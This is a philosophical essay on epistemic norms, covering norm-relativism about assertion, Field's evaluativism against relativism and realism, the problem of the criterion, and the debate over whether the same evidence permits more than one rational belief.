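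His earlier article adds that conventions depend on what the participants believe and expect of each other. If a convention governs breakfast remarks, it is a fact about the people who make those remarks, so it should be the same for every judge. A norm-relativist could answer that the convention is for each judge to use the standards of their own occasion. A community could coherently have such a convention, but we would need evidence that ours does.

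### "The car is outside, but I don't know that it is"

The low rule requires only justification. Like the ordinary justification norm, it therefore seems to permit some speakers to say, "The car is outside, but I don't know that it is," which sounds wrong even in the pub.

Greenough first suggests that remarks of this kind don't always sound wrong. In his example, someone says that six feet of snow will not fall in Alice Springs tomorrow. Asked whether they know this, they say they don't, but repeat that it won't happen. He doesn't find this very odd, because we make predictions all the time even though the future may be open. But he concedes that the suggestion may work only for predictions.

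He prefers to say that the remark raises the standards. By adding "but I don't know that it is", speakers draw attention to the quality of their own evidence, so that the low rule no longer applies. The high rule then forbids the remark. If it requires knowledge, the proof is the one given earlier for "It is raining, but I don't know that it is". If it requires only justification for believing that one knows, the proof goes as follows:

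1. Suppose that the whole remark is correct by the high rule, and therefore that each half is.
2. Since the first half is correct, the speaker is justified in believing "I know that the car is outside".
3. Since the second half is correct, the speaker is justified in believing "I know that I don't know that the car is outside".
4. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the speaker is also justified in believing "I don't know that the car is outside".
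5. Lines 2 and 4 make two contradictory propositions highly probable on the same evidence, which is impossible.

Jonathan Schaffer put a similar objection to Greenough. "Do you know that?" seems a fair challenge to any assertion, however casual, which suggests that knowledge is always the norm. Greenough answered that asking this is aggressive and raises the standards.

This may be right, but it makes the low rule hard to test, because the clearest way to find out whether casual speakers need knowledge is to ask about their knowledge, and on this account asking changes the rule. Gentler challenges don't obviously change it. People who ask "How do you know?" over breakfast are usually satisfied with a good reason. This favours the low rule, but a defender of the ordinary justification norm can also explain it, without making the standard relative to a judge.

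### Does "knows" shift after all?

Greenough calls one objection a "serious worry". Judged by high standards, the driver isn't permitted to believe that the car is outside. But surely anyone who knows something is permitted to believe it, so by those standards the driver doesn't know that the car is outside. Judged by low standards, the driver does know, on the same evidence. Whether "knows" applies to the driver therefore depends on who is judging, and norm-relativism becomes the theory it was meant to replace. Greenough considers three replies.

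One option is to accept the conclusion. Norm-relativism would then need both the norm and "knows" to shift. Greenough calls this eccentric, because the reason for making the norm shift was to keep "knows" fixed.

Another reply is that only the norm for assertion shifts. There is some reason to treat assertion and belief differently, since people who make assertions invite others to rely on them, while believers rely only on themselves. But Greenough finds the reply ad hoc, because the data about belief are just as compelling. He also describes Jones, who expects to drive to work and so stays in bed for another ten minutes. Someone with high standards may say that Jones was wrong to do so, although he told nobody where his car was. It would be strange if the judge's standards applied to acting on a belief but not to the belief itself.

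The reply Greenough takes most seriously is to choose a different high rule. If high standards require knowing that one knows, or justification for believing that one knows, the driver can fail to meet them and still know where the car is. But in some cases the driver seems to meet even these requirements before anyone mentions thieves, and Greenough has to explain those cases away. He suggests that asking whether people know that they know makes us think of more ways they could be wrong, and so raises the standards. This works only if "I know that the car is outside" doesn't raise them too, yet he has just said that "I don't know that it is" does. Perhaps admitting ignorance draws attention to possible errors in a way that claiming knowledge doesn't, but the theory now depends on this subtle psychological difference.

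Another problem remains despite this reply. According to the variability data, the speaker can properly say "I know that the car is outside" before the reminder. By the low rule, it must then be highly probable on the speaker's evidence that they know this. After the reminder, the speaker can properly say "I don't know that the car is outside". Every version of the high rule requires at least justification for what one asserts, so it must be highly probable on the speaker's evidence that they *don't* know. But the evidence is the same in both cases, and they can't both be highly probable. The rules therefore can't allow both remarks unless something besides the norm shifts.

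The best response is probably to deny that "I don't know that it's outside" becomes proper, an option Greenough mentions but sets aside. On this option, the speaker should stop claiming to know where the car is but shouldn't claim not to know. Even so, the version of the high rule that requires justification for believing that one knows must be rejected. The speaker could properly say "I know" before the reminder, so they had this justification then, and they still have the same evidence. The version that requires knowing that one knows can be kept, but then Greenough's view can no longer be said to take the data at face value.

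A rival view that isn't relativist about norms can respond in the same way. On Jason Stanley's certainty norm, what counts as certain varies with context while "knows" stays fixed. Greenough replies that if the speaker can properly say "I don't know that the car is outside", then on Stanley's view this is certain and therefore true, so "knows" shifts after all. The reply fails if the speaker can't properly say this. Vollet's *Certainty and Assertion* (2020) has since defended a view similar to Stanley's, which could explain why the speaker goes quiet after hearing about thieves, but not why the speaker should condemn the earlier assertion.

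### Is the lawyer judging the same thing?

All of this matters only if people re-evaluate earlier remarks as Greenough describes, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Nearly all the participants in Turri's experiment about Maxwell said that he knew where his car was, even though the assistant had just mentioned theft. Maxwell didn't waver, which may have influenced them, but they don't seem to have applied a higher standard for "knows" to him. Kneer and Marsili review experiments on retraction and conclude that speakers aren't required to take back statements that are false at the context of assessment. This counts directly against MacFarlane's rule for withdrawing assertions, and less directly against Greenough's theory, which concerns whether a remark was proper in the first place. Still, people who let a speaker stand by a falsehood may be slow to condemn a remark that nobody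 has shown to be false.

If the speaker does condemn the earlier remark, this may be a mistake. John Hawthorne suggests, about "knows", that people who have just thought of a possible error see themselves as more enlightened and project their new standards onto everyone else, including their past selves. Similarly, people who have just heard about a disaster overestimate risks elsewhere. MacFarlane replies that projection might explain frequent mistakes but not a verdict that people *always* reach, though the Maxwell result suggests that they don't always reach it.

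He also notes that the next day he again says he knows where his car is, and asks whether he is too dense to learn from his mistakes. He concludes that his original claim wasn't a mistake. But we would also expect him to repeat the claim if his worry about thieves was the mistake and soon passed.

The lawyer, on the other hand, may be correctly answering a different question. Courts need to know whether a remark is good enough evidence for a verdict, while the friend only needed to know where the car was. Anyone can accept that the remark was good enough at breakfast but not good enough to convict somebody. Similarly, a critic who says that Jones was wrong to stay in bed may mean only "I wouldn't have risked it", if the critic has an important meeting that depends on Jones being on time. Even the speaker who says "I shouldn't have said that" may be thinking about whether to keep relying on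 the remark.

Relativism is needed only if the lawyer and the friend are answering the same question about the same remark and neither has made a mistake. But then it is hard to see what they are arguing about. In *Assertion, Belief and Disagreement*, Moruzzi objects that truth-relativism about taste leaves out the point of disagreeing, which is to reach agreement by reasoning or by looking at the facts. If the lawyer and the friend both became norm-relativists, each would accept that the other's verdict was correct by the other's standard, and neither would have much reason to keep arguing.

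People who make these judgments don't usually see their own standards this way. MacFarlane discusses Montminy's objection that people who deny knowledge by a strict standard don't think they ought to withdraw the denial after relaxing the standard. He admits that there is something odd about expecting them to, and says that relativism "feels a lot like invariantism" from the inside. Invariantism is the view that the standard for "knows" never changes. If so, the lawyer who condemns the breakfast remark presumably thinks that the friend is applying the wrong standard, and a norm-relativist has to say that the lawyer is wrong about that.

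One could grant the lawyer that this remark wouldn't do in court, then ask whether the speaker should have refused to tell a friend over breakfast where the car was. I suspect most lawyers would say no.

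## Can some standards of reasoning be better than others if none is best?

The lawyer and the friend agree about what counts as evidence, but the aunt who dreamed that the car was gone disagrees with both. Most people would say there is a fact about what is evidence for what, and that she has got it wrong. Hartry Field, an evaluativist, doubts there is such a fact, though he could agree that trusting dreams is a bad way to form beliefs. He ranks norms only by how well they serve particular goals, and he suspects that none is best.

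Field's doubts resemble familiar doubts about moral facts. The natural world, as science describes it, seems to have no room for facts about what people should believe. If such facts existed, it is hard to see how anyone could discover them. They would also be peculiar, because they are supposed to motivate people to reason in certain ways, which ordinary facts don't do by themselves.

### Facts and policies

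Field treats a norm as a policy for forming beliefs, such as "believe what you clearly remember, unless you see something that conflicts with it". One way to write down a policy is to list pairs of circumstances and possible responses, marking some pairs as permitted and others as prohibited. A policy can leave a belief neither required nor forbidden. Field accepts that a policy can also be inconsistent, because people can't work out everything their own rules imply.

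Whether the aunt is justified in believing that the car is gone then depends on what happened and on which norm we apply. Let *w* be a possible world (a complete way things might be, including the aunt's evidence) and *n* a norm. "The aunt is justified" is true at the pair ⟨*w*, *n*⟩ if *n* permits her belief in the circumstances she is in at *w*. With two worlds and two norms, there are four pairs:

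| | Ordinary norm: trust your eyes and memory, but not dreams | Dream norm: trust dreams as well |
|---|---|---|
| She saw the empty parking space | true | true |
| She only dreamed that it was empty | false | true |

Suppose two neighbours discuss whether she is justified. If both use the ordinary norm but only one thinks she looked out of the window, they disagree about the facts and can settle the matter by asking her. If they agree that she only dreamed it, but one of them trusts dreams, they disagree about the norm. They can also disagree about both and reach the same verdict, if one thinks she is justified because she saw the space and the other thinks she is justified because she dreamed of it.

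People may be unsure about both the facts and the norm. Field considers representing this with two measures, one over worlds and one over norms. Suppose a neighbour is 30% confident that the aunt saw the space and 70% confident that she only dreamed it, and gives the ordinary norm a weight of 0.9 and the dream norm 0.1. The neighbour's confidence that she is justified is then 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.37. The 0.3 is an ordinary credence about what happened, but the 0.1 is better understood as how far the neighbour is inclined to go along with the dream norm. It can't be a credence that the dream norm is correct, since Field thinks no norm is.

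### Platforms and trains

Field compares "justified" with "simultaneous". According to special relativity, whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on a frame of reference, roughly a choice of what to treat as being at rest. Before Einstein, people assumed that no frame was needed. Two lightning strikes may be simultaneous relative to a station platform but not relative to a passing train, and neither frame is the right one. Physicists can still call events "simultaneous" without thinking about frames each time, as long as they would accept that a frame has to be supplied.

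The comparison suggests that people could have been using "justified" in a relative way without realising it. Field thinks Newton may have used "simultaneous" this way. If the word stood for the absolute relation Newton believed in, nearly everything he said with it was false, because no such relation exists. The results may be even stranger if it stood for some other relation that special relativity allows. Under one such relation, a single event could have been simultaneous with the births of both Thales and Galileo, which were over two thousand years apart.

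Boghossian, in *Three Kinds of Relativism*, thinks this kind of interpretation is too generous. It would be absurd, for example, to make our ancestors' claim that the soul leaves the body at death true by taking it to be about loss of consciousness. He thinks people before Einstein meant something absolute, and that Einstein discovered a fact about the world that gave us reason to talk differently.

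Whoever is right about Newton, "justified" differs from "simultaneous" in a more important way. Once we know that the lightning strikes were simultaneous relative to the platform but not the train, there is nothing left to argue about. Clarke-Doane points out in *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology* that epistemology isn't like this. If the aunt learns that one norm supports her belief that the car is gone and another doesn't, she still has to decide whether to believe it. Boghossian makes a related point about morality. "Slavery is wrong relative to moral code M" only describes what M implies. A slave-owner and an abolitionist could both accept it, so it can't replace "Slavery is wrong".

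Field agrees that a claim about what a particular norm permits isn't an evaluation. Hazlett's *Expressivism and Convention-Relativism about Epistemic Discourse* quotes a passage in which Field imagines the reply, "Sure that's justified according to that norm; but is it justified?" On Field's view, people who call a belief justified are evaluating it by norms they themselves endorse. This takes his view beyond the comparison with physics, because nobody on the train endorses the train's frame of reference or disapproves of the platform's. It also takes his view beyond Greenough's norm-relativism, which is a theory about which rule applies to a remark.

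### Three ways to answer a hundred questions

Some methods can be better than others even if none is best, as an example with invented figures shows. Three methods are used to answer the same 100 questions, and each may leave some unanswered.

| Method | Answered | Right | Wrong | Reliability when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| B | 70 | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| C | 80 | 68 | 12 | 85% |

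C is better than B, since it answers more questions and is right more often when it does. A is more reliable than either but answers far fewer. Until we decide how much reliability matters compared with getting an answer, we can't say whether A is better or worse than B or C.

Two methods can be incomparable without being equally good. Field points out that A can't be tied with both B and C, because B and C would then be equally good, and C is better than B.

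A more definite goal can settle the ranking. Suppose each right answer adds one point to a method's score and each wrong answer subtracts *k* points. If *k* is 1, A scores 36, B scores 42 and C scores 56. If *k* is 5, they score 28, −14 and 8. C does best when *k* is below 3, A does best when it is above 3, and A and C tie at 32 points when it is exactly 3.

One more right answer for C would break that tie, but incomparability can remain after such an improvement. Suppose someone can say only that a wrong answer is between one and five times as bad as a right answer is good. For this person, A is incomparable with both B and C, and would still be incomparable with C if C got another question right. But C beats B for every value of *k* from zero upwards, so nobody who wants right answers and dislikes wrong ones has any reason to choose B over C. Making the ranking depend on goals therefore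 doesn't make every method the best one for somebody.

Once we fix *k*, at least one of these three methods must be best or tied for best. Among all possible methods, there may be no best one. If checking the evidence once more always made a method slightly more reliable, and took no time or effort, then every method would have a better one, just as every whole number has a larger one. In practice checking takes time, and we would have to weigh that too. A method may also do well on questions about the weather but badly on questions about people's motives. Whether any way of learning does best across all problems is partly a mathematical question. A separate question is whether two people with the same evidence could both be reasonable if one used A and the other used C.

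### Galileo, Bellarmine and "equally correct"

Boghossian's best-known target is a bolder view than Field's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* gives his definition of epistemic relativism, which combines these claims:

- There are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of information justifies.
- People should therefore say only that information justifies a belief according to the epistemic system they accept.
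- There are many fundamentally different epistemic systems, and no facts make any of them more correct than the others.

Relativists usually argue from Galileo's dispute with Cardinal Bellarmine. To settle it fairly, the two men would have needed a neutral standard for choosing between Galileo's telescope and Bellarmine's scripture, but any standard one of them proposed would have looked biased to the other. Relativists infer that no answer is right for both men.

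Relativism doesn't follow from a deadlock between two people, because one of them may be right even if he can't prove it to the other. Steven Hales argues for relativism by elimination. People in such a deadlock can keep arguing, compromise, look for an ambiguity, become sceptics or become relativists, and Hales thinks relativism is the most satisfactory option. Carter objects that a belief can end a quarrel without being true.

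Boghossian thinks that relativism leaves Galileo and Bellarmine with nothing to disagree about. Galileo can claim only that his telescope observations justify Copernicus's theory according to Galileo's system, and Bellarmine can agree while adding that they don't according to his own.

Crispin Wright finds Boghossian's definition unfair. Relativists could let Galileo say simply that the telescope justifies the theory, and hold that this claim is true only relative to some standards. Boghossian has another argument against this version, which he builds on an argument by Mark Richard. Applied to Galileo, it goes roughly like this:

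1. Galileo judges that the telescope justifies the theory, and this is true relative to his standards.
2. He can therefore also judge that it is *true* that the telescope justifies the theory.
3. So he must think that Bellarmine, who denies this, believes something false and has made a mistake.
4. Bellarmine reasoned perfectly from his own standards, so Galileo must think that those standards are mistaken.

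Galileo now seems to think that his own standard is the one correct standard. If he avoids this by saying that Bellarmine has made no mistake, they no longer seem to disagree. Boghossian compares them to someone who says "It is morning" in the morning and someone who says "It is afternoon" in the afternoon.

I think Field can accept all four steps if calling Bellarmine's standards "mistaken" is a way of rejecting them as a bad guide to the heavens. It doesn't follow that only one standard is acceptable, because Galileo can reject every norm that ranks scripture above the telescope and still have countless others to choose from, which agree about telescopes but differ about other things. Likewise, in the hundred-questions example, we could reject B without choosing between A and C.

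Field also objects to the phrase "equally correct", which Boghossian uses to describe what his opponents think of epistemic norms. If norms can't be correct or incorrect, then no norm is more correct than another, but one can still be better, just as a bread knife is no truer than a spoon but is better for cutting bread. In 2001 Boghossian wrote that on such views nothing "epistemically privileges" one set of principles over another, though he has since told Field that this was careless. Field thinks some of Boghossian's later arguments still owe their appeal to our tendency to hear "equally correct" as "equally good".

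This reply works only if Field can say what makes one norm better than another. Bellarmine presumably wanted to know how the planets move, and Galileo's norm was better for that goal. If Bellarmine had wanted only to agree with scripture, no norm could have served him better than his own. Even if they shared a goal, Galileo would have had to show that his norm served it better, and his evidence about the planets came from the telescope, so it already relied on that norm.

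### Using a norm to judge norms

Sankey (2011), in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*, traces this difficulty to the ancient Greek sceptics, as Sextus Empiricus reports them. A tower looks round from a distance and square from close up, so we need a criterion for deciding which appearance to trust. We then need a reason to trust that criterion. We might support it with a second criterion, which needs a third, and so on for ever. We might use the criterion to support itself, which is circular, or assume it, which gives no reason for it. The sceptics concluded that we should suspend judgement.

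Sankey thinks modern relativists use the same argument but draw a different conclusion. They conclude that if nobody can justify any norm, all norms have equal standing, and people are justified in believing whatever their local norms support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Markus Seidel's objection that the argument seems to lead to scepticism instead, because it is unclear how a norm with no justification could justify anything, even locally. Carter adds that the argument assumes that circular reasoning, endless chains of reasons and unsupported starting points never justify anything, although epistemologists have defended each.

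A relativist might answer that the sceptic demands too much, and that a norm can justify beliefs even if people have it only because of how they grew up. Martin Kusch thinks some version of the relativism Boghossian attacks is defensible. But opponents of relativism can also reject the sceptic's demands, so rejecting them isn't by itself a reason to be a relativist.

Sankey follows Roderick Chisholm, who held that we can recognise particular cases of knowledge without first having a criterion. We can then test proposed criteria against these cases. In *Relativism, Particularism and Reflective Equilibrium*, Sankey combines this with reliabilism, the view that a norm gives beliefs real support if it reliably leads to true ones. His example of an alternative norm, in *Witchcraft, Relativism and the Problem of the Criterion* (2009), is the poison oracle of the Azande people of central Africa,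 which answers a question by whether a poisoned chicken dies. If the oracle's answers are no better than chance, a reliabilist will hold that it doesn't support beliefs, even though its users can defend it by consulting it.

Field (2019) takes a broadly similar approach in *Epistemology from a “Naturalistic” (but not Reliabilist) Perspective*, though he doesn't call himself a reliabilist. He proposes to compare possible ways of reasoning by how well they are likely to achieve various goals connected with truth. He then raises a problem that generalises one from David Lewis. Whichever way of reasoning we use to make the comparison seems bound to come out best, in which case the comparison would achieve nothing.

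Some rules do protect themselves in this way. A gambler's rule might be to expect the opposite of whatever has happened so far. If the rule has lost money fifty times in a row, the rule itself implies that it will probably win next time.

The aunt's norm is less secure if she trusts her eyes as well as her dreams. She can write down thirty dreams about the car and look outside each morning. If the dreams were wrong 28 times, she has a reason, by her own norm, to stop trusting them. Field thinks norms can rationally evolve, and this is one way it could happen without a neutral standard. Similarly, Galileo could have pointed his telescope at a distant ship and let Bellarmine check the result when it reached the harbour. Bellarmine might have replied that the heavens are different, but he would have had some reason, by his own standards, to take telescopes more seriously.

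The check must be one that the dreams could fail. Suppose the aunt dreams that the car is gone, believes it because of the dream, and then counts the dream as correct. After thirty mornings of this she has a perfect record, but it is no evidence that her dreams are reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is also a problem for reliabilists, who let people rely on a method without first knowing that it is reliable. On their view, if our eyes are reliable, we could apparently "confirm" this by looking at thirty cars and noting each time that there was a car where we saw one.

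None of this refutes a sceptic who wants a justification for trusting our senses at all. But Field argues in *Epistemology from an Evaluativist Perspective* (2018) that rejecting normative realism should change how we respond to certain kinds of scepticism. He mocks the idea of justification as a fluid whose level we could measure with a dipstick. If it were like that, the sceptic could fairly ask whether our trust in our senses contains any. But if choosing a norm is choosing a policy, the sceptic ought to suggest a better one, and suspending judgement about everything is a poor policy for anyone who has to act.

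### People who don't care about the truth

Many philosophers object that epistemic norms apply to people whatever their goals. Suppose you have excellent evidence that Coney Island's beach holds an even number of grains of sand. Even if you don't care, it would be unreasonable to believe that the number is odd. Saying that true beliefs are valuable in themselves doesn't help much. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* gives the example of a true belief that a ball of dust on the floor last Tuesday was two inches long, which does nothing to improve the world.

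Hazlett imagines Gary, who doesn't care at all whether his beliefs are accurate. Realists can easily explain what is wrong with Gary's beliefs when he ignores the evidence. *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) defines realism as the view that there are truths about epistemic reasons that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, Gary has reasons to follow the evidence whether he cares or not. But this explanation relies on the kind of fact that Field finds mysterious.

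Carter and Chrisman (2011) explain in *Is Epistemic Expressivism Incompatible with Inquiry?* that expressivists ask about the nature of evaluations instead of the nature of values. On Allan Gibbard's version, calling a belief rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it. Expressivists can criticise Gary too, because the norms they accept may forbid ignoring the evidence and make no exception for people who don't care.

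Field can answer in the same way. The norms we use to criticise Gary are our own, so his indifference doesn't exempt him. This explains why we go on calling his beliefs unreasonable, but it doesn't give Gary a reason to change them. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, thinks valid prescriptions about what to believe always come from more general values, such as moral or personal ones. If Gary is a doctor, his patients have a serious complaint about his indifference, but perhaps nobody does if he is only wrong about sand.

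Hazlett defends a different view, convention-relativism. On this view, saying that someone epistemically ought to believe something describes how the belief fares by a conventional set of values, roughly those connected with accuracy. Hazlett compares this to saying that a club's rules forbid eating peas with a spoon. A diner who uses a spoon breaks the rules even if he thinks they are silly, and Gary likewise violates epistemic norms even though he doesn't care about them. But whether Gary should follow those norms remains an open question.

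Hazlett supports this with the example of Andy, who is about to play tennis against Roger Federer. Andy has strong evidence that he will lose, but needs to believe in himself to have any chance. A gambler who tells a friend that Andy epistemically ought not to believe he will win is criticising the belief and warning the friend not to rely on it. A commentator might say the same thing but add that Andy should have exactly this belief. The commentator doesn't seem confused, so Hazlett concludes that calling a belief epistemically bad doesn't always express disapproval.

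Hazlett and Field draw opposite conclusions from similar observations. Field thinks that facts about a particular norm leave open whether a belief is justified, and infers that "justified" must do more than describe. Hazlett thinks that "epistemically ought" leaves open what one really ought to believe, and infers that it only describes. Both could be right, because they are discussing different expressions. "Epistemic" is philosophers' jargon, as Hazlett says, and philosophers can define it by convention. Field mostly discusses whether beliefs are reasonable, and "That's unreasonable" is an ordinary criticism. The commentator's remark would sound odder if it began, "Andy's belief is completely unreasonable."

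### What can anyone tell the aunt?

Suppose the aunt follows her norm with perfect consistency. She trusts her dreams over her eyes, and she relies on her dreams even to judge whether dreams are reliable. She has dreamed that the car is gone, so she believes it is gone, although it is parked outside.

| View | What its defender can tell her |
|---|---|
| Realism | Dreams aren't evidence about cars, and wouldn't be even if everybody trusted them. |
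| Relativism as Boghossian defines it | Your belief is justified by your system but not by mine, and neither system is more correct. |
| Convention-relativism | Your belief does badly by the standards that philosophers call epistemic. Whether you should care is another question. |
| Expressivism | Don't trust your dreams about this. |
| Field's evaluativism | Don't trust your dreams about this. If you want to drive to work, looking out of the window is a better policy. |

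Boghossian's relativist is in the weakest position, because the aunt can accept everything he says and still trust her dreams. Clarke-Doane doubts that even the realist's answer, which sounds the most authoritative, would settle what she should do. If she admitted that she ought to ignore her dreams, she could still invent a rival notion, ought*, on which she ought* to trust them. She would then have to decide which notion to follow. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought to do wouldn't help, since she also ought* to do what she ought* to do. Clarke-Doane concludes that facts alone can't settle such questions. He denies that anything goes, because he thinks we settle them by practical reasoning.

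A realist may answer that someone who sincerely admits she ought to ignore her dreams can't sensibly go on to ask whether to ignore them. That seems right, but an expressivist can explain it just as well. If thinking that she ought to ignore them involves accepting a norm against trusting them, she has already decided by the time she admits it.

Field can give useful advice to someone who forms beliefs from her dreams as long as she wants to drive to work, although she may check his advice against that night's dream. If she doesn't need the car, he can still reject her way of forming beliefs, but he can't show her that it fails to get her anything she wants. A realist can add that she is mistaken about what is evidence for what, but would first have to show that there are facts about this.

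## Does the same evidence always call for the same belief?

When two careful people study the same evidence and disagree, it is hard to say who has gone wrong, if anybody has. In an example from Schultheis's *Belief and Evidence* (2018), Matt and Abby are on the jury in a murder trial. The defendant Jones's glove was at the scene, but so were another suspect's fingerprints. Three witnesses say that Jones owned a gun and was prone to violence, and two others deny it. After going through the evidence separately, Matt, who tends to favour simple hypotheses, is confident that Jones is innocent, while Abby, who will accept a complicated hypothesis if it explains more, is confident that Jones is guilty.

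One of the jurors is confident of something false, but that doesn't settle whether either of them has been irrational. According to evidential uniqueness, a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a proposition, so at least one of the jurors has misjudged the file. (Philosophers also use "uniqueness" for the single-norm assumption about assertion, which is a different claim.) Permissivism is the denial of evidential uniqueness. It implies only that some evidence permits more than one rational attitude, and the file on Jones looks like a good candidate. Permissivists can still agree that everyone with ordinary evidence should believe that Paris is the capital of France.

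### Two people or one, belief or credence

A permissivist may mean that Matt and Abby can rationally reach different verdicts from the same evidence, or that Matt alone could rationally reach either verdict. The second claim is stronger. If Matt has two rational options, two people just like him could each take a different one. But if what is rational depends on a person's way of weighing evidence as well as the evidence itself, Matt and Abby may each have exactly one rational verdict, and these may differ.

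It also matters whether the claim is about belief or credence. You can believe that Jones is guilty, disbelieve it or suspend judgement, but there are infinitely many credences you could have, so uniqueness about credence is much more demanding. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, points out that it implies there is one exact number that measures how confident you should be that more than three hundred elephants exist. Uniqueness about belief also implies that there is a smallest number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that you must see before you can rationally believe that all ravens are black. Schoenfield finds it hard to see what could make such exact claims true.

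One way to defend uniqueness is to deny that the jurors have the same evidence. Alvin Goldman observes that jurors bring a lifetime of different experiences to a trial. Schoenfield replies with an example from Gideon Rosen, about palaeontologists who disagree over what killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence comes mostly from books and papers they can all read. If we counted their other experiences too, even the layout of grocery stores in Ohio might be evidence about dinosaurs, and we could no longer say that palaeontologists have more relevant evidence than anyone else. This reply works better for palaeontologists than for jurors, since what Matt has learned about how witnesses behave is relevant to the trial. But we can suppose that Matt and Abby have told each other all of that as well.

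### White's pills

Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) began much of the present debate. White asks us to imagine two pills. One would make Matt believe that Jones is guilty, and the other would make him believe that Jones is innocent. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that the file permits Matt to believe that Jones is guilty, and also permits him to believe that Jones is innocent.
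2. If Matt swallows one of the pills at random, he will end up with a belief that the file permits.
3. If he studies the file and reasons well, he will also end up with a belief that the file permits.
4. So studying the file seems no better, as a way of finding out the truth, than swallowing a pill.

Since the conclusion is absurd, White rejects the supposition.

Schoenfield answers by appealing to epistemic standards, a person's way of getting from evidence to beliefs and credences. Part of having such standards is regarding them as a good guide to the truth. A random pill would give Matt a true belief half the time, whether or not Jones is guilty. If Matt expects his own standards to give the right verdict in, say, 80 out of 100 trials, he has an excellent reason to read the file. He should also refuse a pill that would change his standards, because he now expects the new ones to be less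 reliable. According to Schultheis, Thomas Kelly also holds that each person has only one rational response to the evidence, and uses this to answer White.

Schoenfield also uses standards to answer another of White's arguments. Tokhadze (2022) explains in *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* that this argument relies on the principle that if evidence makes it rational for one person to believe something, it makes it rational for everybody. White argues that evidence can't support both guilt and innocence, so it can't make both beliefs rational. Schoenfield agrees that evidence can't support both relative to a single set of standards, but thinks there are many permissible sets. The same evidence can then support innocence by Matt's standards and guilt by Abby's.

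### Equally rational, but less reliable?

The reply to the pill argument is harder to defend once Matt accepts that Abby's standards are as rational as his own. Imagine a court clerk who knows only that two equally rational jurors disagree about whether Jones is guilty. One of them must be right, but the clerk has no reason to favour either, so the clerk should give each a 50% chance of being right, the same chance that a random pill would produce a true belief. Schoenfield accepts that reading the file and taking a pill may look equally good from a neutral standpoint. Matt isn't neutral, but he has to explain why he trusts his standards more than Abby's.

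Schoenfield answers that Matt has no reason to prefer his standards that is independent of those standards. But defenders of uniqueness have the same problem, because they can't give an independent reason for thinking that *their* standards are the uniquely rational ones. Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, argues that Schoenfield's appeal to standards doesn't solve the problem, though he thinks a different version of that appeal might. Jackson, in *Permissivist Evidentialism*, adds Ru Ye's point that if Matt did have an independent reason to prefer his standards, they would be objectively better than Abby's, and it would be unclear why hers were still permissible.

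Schoenfield is right that neither side can prove its standards from scratch. But a juror who accepts uniqueness can at least say that Abby has misjudged the evidence. Matt has to say that Abby has judged it perfectly rationally and is still less likely than he is to be right. His position is consistent, but it makes rationality a weaker guide to the truth than most people suppose.

Suppose Matt then learns that he favours simple hypotheses only because of the school he went to, and that he would have agreed with Abby if he had gone to hers. Schoenfield considers two reasons this might worry him. The first is that his belief might be irrational, but the discovery gives him no reason to think so, because both schools taught rational standards. The second is that, setting aside his reasoning about this file, there was always a significant chance that he would end up with a false belief. Schoenfield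 argues that if this were enough to make him give up his belief, the same would be true in every permissive case, and then there would be no permissive cases. Permissivists must therefore say that Matt can keep his belief. Anyone who is sure that he should give it up can use the same argument against permissivism.

### What is good about being rational?

In *Immoderately rational*, Horowitz imagines a stranger handing you a pamphlet that offers epistemic rationality as a birthday present for your little brother. Before you buy it, you might ask what is so good about being rational.

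*How permissive is rationality?* (2021) sets out Horowitz's argument that only extreme views have a good answer. If only one credence in Jones's guilt is rational, then holding it is best for accuracy, judged by that credence. An extreme permissivist, who allows any credences that obey the laws of probability, can say that each of these has higher expected accuracy than any alternative, when the expectation is calculated using those same credences. But a moderate permissivist, who allows some of these credences and forbids others, seems to have no answer.

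To apply Horowitz's example to the jurors, suppose the file permits any credence in Jones's guilt from 0.3 to 0.7, and that Matt's is 0.3 and Abby's is 0.7. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square the distance between the credence and the truth, counting the truth as 1 if Jones is guilty and 0 if not. Abby can then work out how inaccurate she expects other credences to be:

| Credence that Jones is guilty | Permitted? | Inaccuracy that Abby expects |
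|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (her own) | yes | 0.2100 |
| 0.71 | no | 0.2101 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.2500 |
| 0.3 (Matt's) | yes | 0.3700 |

Abby expects the irrational credence 0.71 to be far more accurate than Matt's rational one. So it seems that expected accuracy can't be what separates rational credences from irrational ones.

*How permissive is rationality?* replies on behalf of moderate permissivists. By this measure of accuracy, people expect a credence to be less accurate the further it is from their own. So if the permitted credences are those from 0.3 to 0.7, everyone who holds one of them expects 0.7 to be more accurate than 0.71, which is forbidden. For every forbidden credence, there is a permitted one that all rational people expect to be more accurate. This isn't true of any permitted credence, because anyone who holds it expects it to be more accurate than all the others.

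This separates the two groups, but it explains why rationality is good by appealing to what rational people would prefer, which assumes that we should care what they prefer. The post admits this and points out that the answer Horowitz gives to defenders of uniqueness has the same flaw. It then suggests a different defence of permissivism, based on how much risk of error people may take. Horowitz's question is therefore hard for everybody, not just moderates.

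### Matt at the edge

Schultheis has a more direct argument against moderate permissivism. Just as you can't tell the exact height of a distant tree by looking at it, Matt can't tell exactly where the permitted range begins. If the lowest permitted credence is 0.3, he can reasonably believe only that it is roughly 0.3. Suppose, for simplicity, he thinks it might be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

| If the lowest permitted credence is | Is 0.3 permitted? | Is 0.4 permitted? |
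|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | no | yes |

Matt is certain that 0.4 is rational, but not that 0.3 is. Schultheis thinks it is irrational to choose a risky credence when you know of a safe one, so Matt shouldn't have a credence of 0.3. But we assumed that 0.3 was permitted. The same argument works for the edges of any wide range of permitted credences, so no such range exists.

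Uniqueness doesn't face this problem. If 0.5 is the only rational credence, Matt can't be sure that it's rational, but he can't be sure that any other credence is either, so he has no safer option. Extreme permissivism also avoids the problem, because its range of rational credences has no edges.

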